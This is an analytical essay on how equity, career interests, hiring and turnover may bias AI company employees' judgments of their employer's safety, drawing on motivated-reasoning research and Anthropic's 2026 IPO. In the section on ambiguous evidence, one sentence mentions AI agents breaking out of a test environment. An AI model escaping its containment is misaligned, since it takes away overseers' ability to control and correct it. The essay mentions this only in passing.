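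The same researchers then tested whether people believe their own biased figures. They put 112 participants into groups of four, with a buyer, a seller and an adviser for each, and had them value a company. The advisers first gave their clients a public opinion. Each adviser then gave the experimenters a private valuation, and earned an extra $3 if it was within $3 million of the figure reached by a panel of finance and accounting professors. Advisers who had only been exaggerating to support their clients now had a reason to write down what they really thought. The panel's figure was $14 million, but the sellers' advisers valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

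How the advisers were paid made no significant difference to their private valuations. Some received a flat fee, some earned more when their client got a better price, and some hoped that a satisfied client would give them more business. In a third experiment every adviser received a flat fee, and the gap between the two sides appeared again, at $16.5 million against $11.3 million. Working for one side was enough to bias their judgment, even when their pay did not depend on the price. Moore and colleagues suggest that people may notice the influence of money more easily because it is an obvious outside reason for taking a side.

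These experiments paid only a few dollars, so they are weak evidence about the effect of a shareholding that could change an employee's life. But they do suggest that employees would still be biased without the shares. A safety researcher on a fixed salary who has spent a year defending her company's methods to outsiders is in much the same position as the advisers on a flat fee. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) uses the term "moral seduction" for the way conflicts of interest compromise professionals without their noticing.

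### Better than average, and less biased than most

People tend to rate themselves above average on many good qualities, which psychologists call the better-than-average effect. A 2020 meta-analysis by Ethan Zell and colleagues found the effect robust. But in experiments by David Dunning and colleagues, which Kunda describes, people were more likely to rate themselves above average on ambiguous traits than on clear ones. Someone can count as unusually sensitive by being a good listener or by being moved by music, and people tend to choose the definition that suits them. When the experimenters supplied a specific definition, the effect shrank.

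"Careful" is about as ambiguous a description of an AI company as "sensitive" is of a person. An employee of one company might think of the alignment research it publishes, while an employee of another thinks of the launches it has delayed or the outside testers it lets in. Each company could come first by its own employees' definition without anyone getting a fact wrong. However, Dunning's participants were judging themselves, and it is a further assumption that people judge their employers in the same way.

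Knowing about this distortion may not be enough to correct for it, because people are poor at seeing bias in themselves. Emily Pronin, Daniel Lin and Lee Ross named this failing the bias blind spot in 2002. Their participants read descriptions of common biases and rated themselves as less prone to them than other people were. Participants who had rated themselves better than average mostly stood by their ratings even after reading how such a bias might have affected them. In 2021 Subramanya Prasad Chandrashekar and colleagues repeated part of this work and also found that participants thought themselves less biased than others.

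The lawsuit and valuation experiments fit the same pattern. When Babcock and colleagues told negotiators about the self-serving bias in advance, the warning changed neither their predictions nor their chances of settling. The negotiators expected the other side to be biased but seemed to think they were immune themselves. Advisers in the valuation experiment admitted to some bias, but far too little. Buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their figure by about $130,000, but on average they were $4.2 million below the experts. In the third experiment, 57% of advisers bet that they were within $1.5 million of the experts' figure, but only 25% were.

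The blind spot makes it harder for someone at an AI company to correct a low opinion of a rival by listening to its staff. If she attributes their confidence to self-interest and her own to experience, she will learn nothing from them, while they dismiss her in the same way. The blind spot also affects the companies' critics. Someone who has built a career on warning about AI also has something to lose by changing his mind. In Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?*, Dan Kahan, who studies how people reason about politically charged science, says that even careful analysis by expert scientists can be biased towards the results they hope for. He adds that knowing this should humble people, unless they notice motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them.

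### Could different beliefs explain it instead?

Many studies of motivated reasoning do not clearly separate the effects of what people want from the effects of what they already believe. People who want different things usually also start with different beliefs, which can reasonably lead them to read the same evidence differently. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand raised this objection to research on political reasoning in 2020, and it applies directly to AI companies.

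Suppose two engineers consider the same model. From past experience, one thinks there is a 10% chance that it is dangerous and the other thinks there is a 50% chance. They run a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and raises a false alarm for 20% of safe ones, and the alarm goes off. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, the chance of danger is now

- for the first engineer, (0.1 × 0.8) ÷ (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or about 31%
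- for the second engineer, (0.5 × 0.8) ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2), or 80%

The first engineer should therefore conclude that the alarm is probably false. She will seem to her colleague to be explaining away bad news, even though both of them followed the rule exactly and she became three times as worried as before. If she also holds shares in the company, an observer might blame the shares for her conclusion, but could not tell from her answer whether they influenced it.

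In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one finding that it deterred crime and one finding that it did not. Each side found more fault with the methods of the study it disagreed with. That could be motivated reasoning, but it is also sensible to look harder at a study that contradicts what one has good reason to believe. Kunda herself raised this difficulty in 1990 and applied it to two early studies with an invented enzyme test, in which people who tested positive thought the test less accurate. Young people who have always been healthy have some reason to doubt a test that says they are ill.

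One of her own experiments partly avoids this problem. People read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who drank a lot of it found the article less convincing than women who drank little. Men who drank a lot showed no such doubts, though they presumably had much the same beliefs about coffee. The women's doubts also disappeared when the article described the health risk as minor. Prior beliefs alone do not easily explain that pattern. However, the experiment did not randomly assign people to be heavy or light coffee drinkers.

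Studies can avoid the objection by assigning the interest itself at random. Randomising the evidence is not enough, as Tappin, Pennycook and Rand stress, because the people who read it still differ in what they already believe. In the lawsuit, the classroom trial and the auditing study, chance decided who was on which side, so the two sides held the same beliefs on average before they started. Any difference in their conclusions must then come from the assignment. Kunda and William Klein used this design with a quiz. Their participants watched a man answer a set of history questions perfectly, and expected to play either with him or against him. Those who expected to play against him rated him as less good at history, thought the average student better at it, and attributed more of his score to luck. They still thought him better than average, because his perfect score gave them no grounds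 to think otherwise.

Random assignment shows that taking a side changes what people believe, but it doesn't fully show that wanting to win is the reason. Spamann prefers the neutral term "role-induced bias" because the bias persists after people have given up the role and have nothing left to gain. Preparing one side of a case may simply make that side's arguments easier to remember. However, *Role Induced Bias in Court* (Engel and Glockner, 2014) reports greater bias in people who more strongly wanted their side to win. This is some evidence that motive plays a part, but it is a correlation, and people may have come to want to win because they had convinced themselves that their side was right.

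None of this work involved people at AI companies, who choose their employers partly because of what they already think about safety, rather than being assigned to them at random. Even if a survey found that every company's staff ranked their own company as the most careful, it would not show which of them were wrong, or whether self-interest had misled them. Following the same people over time would be more informative. If employees' estimates of the danger rose soon after they sold their shares, with no change in the evidence, prior beliefs would be a poor explanation for the change.

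### Does judging an AI company's safety invite this bias?

Motivated reasoning depends on ambiguous evidence, but very little ambiguity is enough to bias judgment, according to Management And Accounting Web's summary of an article by Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore on the accounting scandals. One source of ambiguity is the choice of comparison. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes a study of pay talks between teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, in which the two sides had self-serving views of which other districts resembled theirs. Autor cautions that some of this may have been tactics, since the negotiators were experienced professionals. An employee who wonders whether her AI company is careful has an even wider choice of comparisons, from its most reckless rival to a nuclear power station.

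On Kunda's account, wishes should influence judgment much less when the evidence is clear than when it is ambiguous. Evidence about AI can be either. It is very uncertain whether a company's methods will control a superintelligence, and an intelligent person can make a respectable case for almost any answer, but the evidence on whether its agents broke out of a test environment last month is clear. The events of 2026 fit Kunda's account. Pachocki's warning after the Hugging Face attack, and many employees' private doubts about releasing their best models, suggest that people inside the companies can reach conclusions they would much rather avoid.

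Feedback should help people correct a bias, but the experiments offer less direct evidence on this, and that evidence is not very encouraging. Babcock and colleagues reason that a litigant could discover his bias only by repeatedly going to trial and doing worse than he expected, and even then he might blame the judges. The auditors averaged five years in the profession, and their experience did not protect them. AI companies get fast feedback on ordinary failures, since millions of users will soon find out whether a model gives dangerous advice or deletes their files. They get no feedback on whether their precautions would prevent a catastrophe, because a company that has merely been lucky has the same record as a careful one until something goes badly wrong. An employee may therefore become well calibrated about everyday safety and carry that confidence over to a problem on which her judgment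 has never been tested.

High stakes can make people more biased or less. The women in the caffeine experiment resisted the evidence only when it threatened them with something serious. But people also think harder when being wrong would have serious consequences. In several experiments that Kunda reviews, participants who expected to justify their judgments to others showed less of some common biases, provided they knew this before they saw the evidence. She suspected that this would not hold for people who also wanted a particular answer, since they might put the extra effort into justifying it better. In 1990 nobody had properly tested this. The later experiments that paid for accuracy still found bias, though the rewards were small.

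An AI catastrophe would kill the companies' employees along with everyone else, so they have as strong a reason as anyone to judge the danger correctly. But this may not have much effect on their day-to-day reasoning. Moore and colleagues argue that immediate and certain pressures influence judgment more than distant and unlikely ones, which is why the threat of prison does not keep auditors objective. An auditor knows his client personally, while the investors he might harm are strangers and prosecution is improbable. The comparison is not exact, because the danger from AI may be only a few years away and many AI employees think it quite likely. But one employee's opinion seldom changes what her company does. If she wrongly decides that her work is safe, the world's risk stays almost the same, but she could lose her job if she decides that it is dangerous.

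## What do employees stand to lose if their company slows down?

Frontier AI companies pay their staff partly in equity, which is worth most if the company keeps growing. An employee who decides that her company is moving too fast could therefore lose a lot of money if it slowed down, even if she kept her job.

### Salary and shares

A reader of Carlsmith's post about joining Anthropic put the company's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 in 2025. Carlsmith says equity is a large fraction of total pay. Equity usually comes as stock options or restricted stock units. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance, so it pays off only if the share price rises above that level. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share.

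American technology companies commonly vest equity grants over four years, with nothing vesting during the first, so someone who leaves after two years keeps half of her grant. Anthropic had fewer than 1,000 employees at the end of 2024, according to IANS's *Anthropic IPO creates over 5,000 of its employees millionaires* (2026), and about 5,300 by September 2026. At least four in five have therefore been there for less than two years, and on a four-year schedule none of them would yet own their whole first grant.

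Without a public market, shares in a private company are hard to sell even after they vest, so the companies occasionally organise tender offers, in which investors buy shares from staff at a set price. Current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI has still not listed. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) puts OpenAI's latest, reduced valuation target at $1.25 trillion, but shares may not have sold at that price.

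Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, so its employees can look up what their shares are worth. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports from the company's filing that employees held about 1.8 billion options, with an average purchase price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other awards. At the first day's closing price of $97.17, these were worth over $270 billion in total. The article also cites estimates by Hill.com, based on a model rather than payroll records, that nearly every employee was now a millionaire on paper and that up to 2,800 held more than $10 million. These estimates would put the typical employee's holding at around $10 million.

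Anthropic's market value fell by about 24% between its first close and the following week's low, then more than recovered. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) counts 13.4 billion shares outstanding, which made the company worth about $1.3 trillion at the first close. Cameron gives a similar figure of $1.27 trillion. The following week's low was $73.85 a share, according to AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), which made the company worth just under $1 trillion. By 3 December the shares had reached $122.14, according to ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026), which made it worth about $1.6 trillion. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) suggests a larger fall of more than 40%, from about $1.76 trillion at the first close to closer to $1 trillion nine days later. But the $1.76 trillion figure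 implies about 18 billion shares, and probably includes some that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, such as those behind staff options.

Most employees could not sell all their shares at the listing because they had agreed to a lock-up, a period during which insiders may not sell. Anthropic's terms were looser than usual. MarketWatch reports that current and former employees, along with directors and officers other than the founders, could together sell up to 315 million shares on the first day. More shares, including investors' and employees', unlock on 15 December and on three dates in January and February. A much larger batch unlocks after the annual results, and the rest unlock in stages over the next year. If Anthropic announced a serious slowdown this winter, the share price would react before many employees could sell their locked shares.

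### An illustrative loss

An employee with $8 million in company shares would lose $1.2 million if a slowdown cut the share price by 15%. These figures are illustrative, though a holding of that size would not be unusual at Anthropic.

Suppose the slowdown also lowers her own risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. Economists price such changes using the value of a statistical life, which they work out from what people will pay to avoid small risks. The US Department of Transportation uses a value of $13.7 million, in 2024 prices. This is the total that 100,000 people would pay if each paid $137 to remove a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, which would save one life on average. A one-point reduction in her risk is worth a hundredth of that total, or $137,000, so by this measure she loses almost nine times as much as she gains.

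The gap may be much smaller, because the official figure describes an average American and wealthy people will usually pay more for safety. If what people will pay rises in proportion to income, someone with nine times the average income would value the same reduction at about $1.23 million, and would be slightly better off with the slowdown. The $1.2 million loss is also before tax, so if tax would have taken half, she is only $600,000 poorer. If she has a partner and two children and values their lives as she values her own, the family's extra safety is worth $548,000 even at the official figure, which nearly offsets the after-tax loss.

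If a slowdown cut everyone's risk of death by one percentage point, the benefit to some 340 million Americans would be worth about $47 trillion at the official figure. That estimate is very rough, because the official figure comes from much smaller risks and a slowdown would also delay whatever good AI does. But it is nearly 200 times the roughly $240 billion that shareholders would lose if a company worth $1.6 trillion fell 15% in value. The employee gains only the safety of her own household, while her shares expose her to the loss far more than an ordinary citizen. It can therefore be in her interest to oppose a slowdown that would be very good for the country.

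But few employees could cause a slowdown on their own. If her objection had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing one, her expected loss on the shares would be $1,200 and her expected gain in safety would be worth $137. Both amounts are small compared with the unvested shares she would forfeit if her managers decided she was a nuisance and pushed her out.

The founders have far more influence, and far more money at stake. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*, puts each of the seven founders' holdings at about $20 billion and reports that they jointly control 50.1% of the shareholder votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock that gives employees votes on certain limited matters. Anthropic chose the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust because they have no financial interest in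 the company, and they can generally choose a majority of its board. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

### Which slowdown would hurt the shares?

Whether a slowdown lowers the share price, as the example assumes, probably depends on who slows down. If Anthropic slowed alone, investors would expect its rivals to take its customers. If every company slowed equally, Anthropic would keep its place in an industry that might grow more slowly. If only its rivals slowed, Anthropic's shares should rise. An employee who cared only about her shares would therefore hold the own-company exception, and would usually prefer a shared slowdown to Anthropic slowing alone.

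Anthropic's filing is consistent with that ranking. As Mowshowitz reads it, the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but wants any other pacing measure to apply to the whole industry. In his reading, its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and it expects to lose to its rivals without it. However, a company that cared only about safety could also refuse to slow down alone if it thought that doing so would hand the lead to a more careless company.

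Investors evidently don't punish every announcement of a slowdown. Anthropic's shares rose 15.86% on 30 November, the day Amodei announced the six-week training delay and proposed limits on the whole industry (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher*, 2026). This is only a small piece of evidence, since the announcement may have had little to do with the rise. The wider market also went up, and Anthropic's shares had already gained more than 10% in the previous session. Six weeks is also a short delay.

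Ordinary trading has changed the value of these holdings by more than the 15% loss in the example. Shares worth $8 million at the first close were worth about $6.1 million at the low and $10.1 million on 3 December. An employee used to such swings may worry less about that loss than the dollar figure suggests.

Staff at Google DeepMind and Meta have less reason to worry about AI's effect on their shares, because Alphabet and Meta have been listed for years and earn most of their revenue from advertising. Yet by Trask's calculation, Anthropic's employees were about five times as likely as Google DeepMind's to sign the July letter, the opposite of what one might expect if equity were the main influence on opinion. This evidence isn't decisive. The signatories asked for ways to slow everyone together, which threatens Anthropic's shares less than slowing alone, and Anthropic has also recruited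 heavily among people already worried about AI.

### Own-company shares and optimism in other industries

Employees elsewhere are often too optimistic about their employer's shares. The economist Shlomo Benartzi studied American retirement plans in 2001 and found that employees put about 40% of their discretionary contributions into company stock at the firms whose shares had done best over the previous ten years, compared with about 10% at the firms whose shares had done worst. Shares that employees bought more heavily did not do better afterwards. Anthropic's employees have seen their company grow enormously in five years, so they could easily make the same mistake.

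Google ran internal prediction markets in which employees bet on questions such as whether a project would finish on time. Bo Cowgill, Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz reported in 2009 that the prices were too optimistic about outcomes that were good for Google, and more so after its shares had risen. Employees could win prizes for being right, so they had some reason not to fool themselves. A similar bias would be worrying at an AI company, where a rising share price might make a safety plan look better even though the plan hadn't changed.

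Ing-Haw Cheng, Sahil Raina and Wei Xiong (2014) traced the home purchases of mid-level managers who worked on mortgage-backed securities during the American housing bubble. If these managers had secretly expected a crash, they would probably have sold their houses or put off buying. On the whole they did neither, and some bought larger houses near the peak. They seem to have believed what their industry was telling everyone else. The study could not establish whether their pay caused that belief or whether people who were already optimistic had gone into the business.

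Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo avoided this problem by giving randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian stocks to trade before Israel's 2015 election. These voters became a few percentage points more likely to support parties that favoured the peace process. Jha and Shayo think the stocks led people to learn more about the economic costs of conflict, so the change may not have been bias. But the sums were tiny compared with an AI researcher's equity, and they still influenced people's opinions about a conflict in which lives were at stake.

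Some evidence also supports employees' judgment. Ilona Babenko and Rik Sen found in 2016 that firms whose ordinary employees bought more stock through company purchase plans went on to have higher returns, which suggests that staff often know something useful. But share prices eventually show whether such optimism was justified. Staff who buy shares because they know sales are going well may not know as much about whether anyone can control a superintelligence.

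### Taking equity and giving it away

A reader commenting on Carlsmith's post asked why someone who would help shape Claude's character was comfortable holding shares that could lose a lot of value if he judged further training unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He worried that it could distort his actions as well as his beliefs, since what is best for a shareholder may not be best for the world.

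He decided to accept the equity anyway, at least at first. He mentioned being able to give some of the money away, but also security, freedom to choose his next job and the ability to help his family. He planned to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, and to give up the shares later if his role seemed to require it. He left open whether companies should pay safety staff in cash instead. He also pointed out that refusing shares would not remove every financial pressure, because a person may keep quiet to protect a salary.

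An Anthropic employee who had pledged half of their equity to charity was less worried. The employee wrote that the decision to pledge had been fairly easy, so the value of the rest seemed unlikely to be influencing decisions that mattered far more to the world. They also could not remember ever thinking about the share price while arguing inside the company for something commercially costly. When another reader objected that people are not aware of everything that influences them, the employee agreed that outsiders had good reason to be sceptical, but still thought that the equity was a tiny part of their own bias. The scepticism seems right, given the results of the experiments on the bias blind spot. The employee's fairly easy decision to give up half is better evidence than their memory of what they were thinking, because it is something they did.

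Giving shares to charity changes the incentive but doesn't remove it. If the company succeeds, the donated shares bring more money to causes the donor cares about instead of to her, and Anthropic's donation matching can make that amount much larger. According to an employee who helps colleagues plan their giving, the company adds three dollars for each dollar that relatively early staff give, on up to half of their equity, and one dollar for each dollar that later staff give, on up to a quarter of theirs.

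Suppose an early employee with $8 million in shares pledges half to charity, and a match turns that $4 million into $16 million. If the match is also in shares and the price falls 15%, she loses $600,000 and the charities lose $2.4 million. Without the pledge, she would have lost $1.2 million and the charities would have lost nothing. The pledge halves her personal stake, but counting the charities' money, which she also cares about, it raises the amount that depends on the share price from $8 million to $20 million.

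The employee with the half pledge also said that colleagues will give far more to similar causes. The employee estimated that 99% of their altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed would remain if they owned no shares. If so, even a researcher who takes only cash could hope for a high share price because of the good her friends will do with the money. The charities that expect these donations, including those that study or criticise AI companies, also stand to gain from a high share price.

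Someone who cared only about doing good should not let this turn her against a slowdown she was sure would work, because a few million dollars for charity matters far less than one percentage point of everyone's chance of survival. Motivated reasoning is a greater danger when she is unsure whether slowing down would help. She can then tell herself and her colleagues that the company's success pays for safety research and saves lives. The dispassionate observer in Kunda's account would find that argument respectable, but not "I would like to be richer."

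The founders' pledges are less firm. All seven have promised 80% of their equity to charity, but Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that the promises are voluntary and not legally binding. Because the founders can still change their minds, they keep an ordinary financial interest in the shares until they give them away.

Shares can also make an employee's warnings more persuasive. If she owns shares and still argues for an expensive delay, she is making a statement against interest, a claim that harms the speaker if people believe it. One reader of Carlsmith's post thought this could work well inside a company, where she can tell colleagues that she will lose money along with them, but expected it to fail with the public, since many people already suspect that talk of extinction is good for business.

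### Status, computing power and visas

The employee who had pledged half thought that a stable, high-status job and the pleasure of being in the know distorted their judgment far more than the shares did. Some employees would lose more of these things in a slowdown than others. Alignment researchers might become more important and get more computing power for their experiments. People who train the newest models could lose both, and might spend a year on work that interests them less. So the two groups have opposite career interests, even if they hold the same shares.

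Access to computing power is particularly hard to replace. A physicist who leaves one good university can usually continue her work at another, but only a few companies can afford the largest training runs. Someone who wants to study the most capable models before the public sees them has to work for one of those companies, or for an outside group that they give early access.

For foreign employees, the more urgent concern may be their right to stay in the country. A worker on an H-1B visa, the usual American visa for skilled employees, generally has up to 60 days after her job ends to find another sponsor, change her immigration status or leave. Moving to a different project during a slowdown would not normally put her visa at risk, but being laid off or resigning in protest would. A colleague with American citizenship could resign without that risk.

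AI may also make jobs less secure for everyone in the field. An engineer who expects models to take over most of her work within a few years cannot count on a long career of high salaries. Her shares are a kind of insurance, since they should rise if AI replaces people like her. But they only insure her well if her company is one of those that succeed, which gives her another reason to want it ahead of its competitors.

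### Would a pause drive researchers to rivals?

*Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post written shortly after the OpenAI board fired Altman in November 2023, argues that a company that paused might lose the people it most needed to keep. A pause would most disrupt the work of researchers who improve the models' capabilities. These researchers tend to have high status and long-standing connections, so they could organise resistance. They could also join a rival that had not paused, and take their skills and inside knowledge with them. The paused company would fall behind and its rival would speed up, so any company that foresaw this would be reluctant to pause.

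OpenAI's staff had just shown how much power they had. Almost all of them threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, and he was back as chief executive within days. California law also makes it easy to change employers, because it voids nearly all agreements not to work for a competitor.

The post suggests that a company could keep people by warning them well in advance that a pause was likely, planning their new roles, or offering them years of paid leave. One reader suggested paying people mainly in money that would hold its value during a pause, and a second wanted companies to buy back the shares their staff already held. A third thought the disruption need not be so bad, since software companies often move people between very different teams, and those who run servers or clean data could carry on much as before.

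Equity can encourage employees to stay through a pause or to leave, depending on how far the share price falls. An employee who leaves for a rival forfeits her unvested shares, and most of Anthropic's staff are new enough to have a lot of them. If a pause cut the share price by 15%, an employee who left would still give up most of what those shares had been worth. If it cut the price by 80%, a rival could easily offer more. Staff are therefore most likely to leave when investors expect a long pause that no other company will join.

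The argument may also be weaker than it was in 2023, because AI now does much more of the research. If models write most of the code, a rival gains less from each extra engineer. But the rival could still learn a great deal from one person who knew how another company had trained its best model. All of this is untested, because the pauses so far have been too short to give researchers much reason to leave. The argument is also only against one company pausing alone, since a frustrated researcher would have few places to go if all the leading companies paused together.

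### Can employees afford to object?

Researchers could also change jobs easily, which limits how much money influences them. Many could earn well at another AI company, a bank or a software firm. In 2025 Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Very few people get such offers, but much smaller ones would still provide a comfortable living. Some have given up equity on principle, as Jacob Coxon did when he resigned from Anthropic. According to Nolan, Anthropic's founders left OpenAI largely because they thought its leaders were not taking safety seriously. They became far richer as a result, though they could hardly have counted on that.

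A well-paid job at another frontier AI company would free an employee only from her current employer's interests, because she would probably receive shares in the new company and then have a reason to want it to win. To escape the financial interest altogether, she would have to leave the industry, usually for less money and without access to the best models.

How much an employee can afford to lose also depends on when she joined. An early employee who has sold a few million dollars of shares could live on the proceeds and say what she likes, while a new recruit may have moved across the world for a grant that has not begun to vest. Even vested shares have not always been safe, since OpenAI once tied them to exit agreements. The end of Anthropic's lock-up will be a rough test of how much fear for their shares has kept employees quiet. If it has, more of them should speak out or resign as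 they become able to sell, starting on 15 December. More criticism from those who stay would be stronger evidence than resignations, since some people will leave simply because they are rich.

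## How do hiring and turnover shape opinion inside a company?

A company's employees can, as a group, come to think the company is safe without anyone changing their mind, because the people who doubted it have left or never joined. This is a selection effect, a difference in a group's opinions that comes from who joins, stays or leaves.

Suppose a company starts with 50 employees who are worried about its safety and 50 who are confident in it. Each year 25% of the worried employees and 5% of the confident ones leave, and nobody joins. After three years, about 21 worried employees (50 × 0.75³) and about 43 confident ones (50 × 0.95³) remain. The confident share has risen from 50% to 67%, though nobody has changed their mind.

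Current and former employees together are evenly divided, but 29 of the 36 who left were worried. A newcomer who asked around would therefore find that two out of three colleagues were confident, and might take this as the view of people who know the company well.

Real companies also hire, which can weaken the effect or strengthen it. The table keeps the same departure rates and changes only the hiring.

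| Hiring | Confident share after three years |
|---|---|
| Nobody joins | 67% |
| The company replaces everyone who leaves, and half the recruits are confident | 63% |
| The company doubles in size each year, and half the recruits are confident | 54% |
| The company doubles in size each year, and 70% of the recruits are confident | 72% |

When a company doubles in size every year, the views of its recruits shape opinion inside it much more than departures do. Frontier AI companies have grown at least this fast. Pasricha reported in *Pro Weekly* that during 2023 Anthropic grew from 85 employees to 300, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic now has about 5,300 employees, so the 85 it had at the start of 2023 would make up less than 2% of its staff even if none of them had left.

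### Who applies

People who think AI is mostly hype, or that it is wrong to build more powerful AI, are unlikely to apply to a frontier AI company. Most applicants therefore already believe that the technology matters a great deal and that working on it is acceptable.

Recruits also choose between companies. In his November essay, Amodei wrote that many of Anthropic's recruits had joined because of a responsible practice it was known for. He asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why they turned them down*). Amodei said in 2024 that after hearing this five times, a rival "gets really sick of it" and ends up with a team doing the same thing.

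This may well improve the rivals. It also means many employees thought Anthropic was the most careful company before they started working there. If a survey found that Anthropic's staff rank it first for safety, the result would partly reflect their reasons for joining. They could still be right, since a careful company should attract people who value care, but a company with only a reputation for care would attract them too.

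Some recruits choose for other reasons. *Some Memories of Early Anthropic* (Vendrov, 2026) describes how Vendrov hesitated in 2022 between Anthropic and a two-month contract with OpenAI's governance team. An Anthropic co-founder told him that serious people in Washington were watching AI closely and trusted the co-founder himself. Vendrov thinks he decided to join at that moment. This is one person's memory of taking a junior job, but a leader's apparent influence seems to have mattered more to him than any evidence about safety practices.

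### Who gets hired

In its early years, Anthropic screened recruits with a "culture interview", even for back-office jobs. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026) reproduces a Washington Post report in which a hiring manager tells a rejected candidate that the interview is "a bit of an 'are you ready for the cult' interview". Vendrov remembers that a recruiter asked if he would like to pledge two-thirds of his equity to charity and mentioned that all the co-founders had done so.

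According to Fore (2026), in *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*, by August 2026 interviewers were asking candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up AI for safety reasons and its shares fell to zero. The question is sensible, because someone who could not bear to lose the money is more likely to persuade herself later that a dangerous model is safe. But candidates can rehearse an answer, and some were paying more than $4,000 for private coaching to help them get hired. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous forum for employees, that they had answered honestly and admitted they would be unhappy. If Anthropic rejects people for such answers, it may favour those who tell their employer what it wants to hear, which is a bad trait in anyone who may have to report a failed safety test.

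The question also concerns only money. A candidate who would gladly lose her shares may still be quite sure that Anthropic will know when to stop, and her answer would not show whether that confidence is justified.

Interviewers may also prefer candidates who share the company's outlook. The Washington Post found that staff treat certain beliefs as obvious, including that AI will inevitably surpass people and that the United States must limit China's AI development. The belief that somebody will build powerful AI anyway is one of the main arguments for the own-company exception. If a company hires people who already hold that belief, its employees will rarely hear anyone question it.

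The effects of small preferences at successive stages multiply. Suppose 60% of applicants are confident in the company, and interviewers accept confident applicants one and a half times as often as worried ones. The odds of being confident rise from 3 to 2 among applicants to 9 to 4 among recruits, so 69% of recruits are confident. That is close to the figure in the last row of the table. The interviewers may simply feel that worried candidates would fit in slightly less well, without rejecting anyone for being worried.

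### Who rises and who leaves

Promotion affects whose opinion counts. If two-thirds of a company's staff are confident, and managers promote confident people one and a half times as often as others at each of two levels, the odds that a senior employee is confident are 2 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 4.5 to 1, which is about 82%. This could happen without any hostility to safety, because someone who often asks for delays will usually have finished fewer products.

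These numbers are invented, and promotion at Anthropic could just as easily favour worried people. Its earliest employees have had the longest time to rise, and Nolan reports that most of them came from the AI safety community. Amodei wrote in a 2022 memo, which Slashdot quotes, that there was a 20 to 30 per cent chance that AGI would destroy humanity or permanently stunt it. Senior people at OpenAI and Meta also signed the July letter. Evidently people can reach the top of these companies while thinking that AI is very dangerous, though it may be harder if they think the company should not be building it.

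Hiring also influences who has formal power at Anthropic. Mowshowitz concluded that employees and founders can together vote to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's main independent check. If that is correct, Anthropic chooses some of those voters whenever it hires.

The evidence on departures is thin. A 2026 article on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), *末日布道、地下派对和隐身的老板娘*, puts Anthropic's voluntary departure rate at only 1%, but the origin of that figure is unclear. If the figure is right, departures can hardly have changed the overall balance of opinion. Even if everyone who left was worried, a workforce that began evenly divided between worried and confident employees would be less than 52% confident after three years.

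Anthropic's turnover rate may be low partly because most of its staff are new. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimates that the median employee has been there for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). On the usual vesting schedule, employees receive none of their first stock grant until they have worked for a year. More than half of the staff would still be waiting, so an employee with doubts has a strong reason to stay a few more months. More people may leave after their first year.

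A few departures can also matter a great deal if they come from one team. One per cent of 5,300 employees is 53 people. If that many left in a year from across the company, the balance of opinion would barely change, but if most of them came from a safety team of 100, the team would lose about half its members. The seven people who left OpenAI to found Anthropic probably left OpenAI less worried about safety, and certainly
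created a company that was more worried than OpenAI. To measure this effect properly, a company would have to record what people thought about its safety when they joined and when they left, and compare those who left with those who stayed.

### When the most optimistic company decides

Selection can also distort a decision that several companies face at once. Suppose five companies could each hand most of their research over to AI systems, and the danger would be the same whichever one did it. If four decide against it and one goes ahead, the world still faces the danger. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic company, however sensible the average opinion is.

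Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, analyse this problem with a simple model. Several agents can each undertake some initiative, and all of them care only about the common good. None of them knows the initiative's true value. Each makes an estimate that is as likely to be too high as too low, and acts if the estimate is above zero. If the initiative is in fact harmful, then

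chance that somebody undertakes it = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

where p is the chance that any one agent mistakes it for a good idea, and N is the number of agents. Suppose the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single agent then has a 16% chance of making the mistake. With four agents, the chance that at least one of them makes it is about 50%, and with five it is 58%.

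Nobody in this model is selfish, and the estimates are right on average. If hiring and turnover also made every company too optimistic, raising each estimate by half a standard deviation, each company would have a 31% chance of making the mistake, and the chance that at least one of five companies made it would rise from 58% to 84%.

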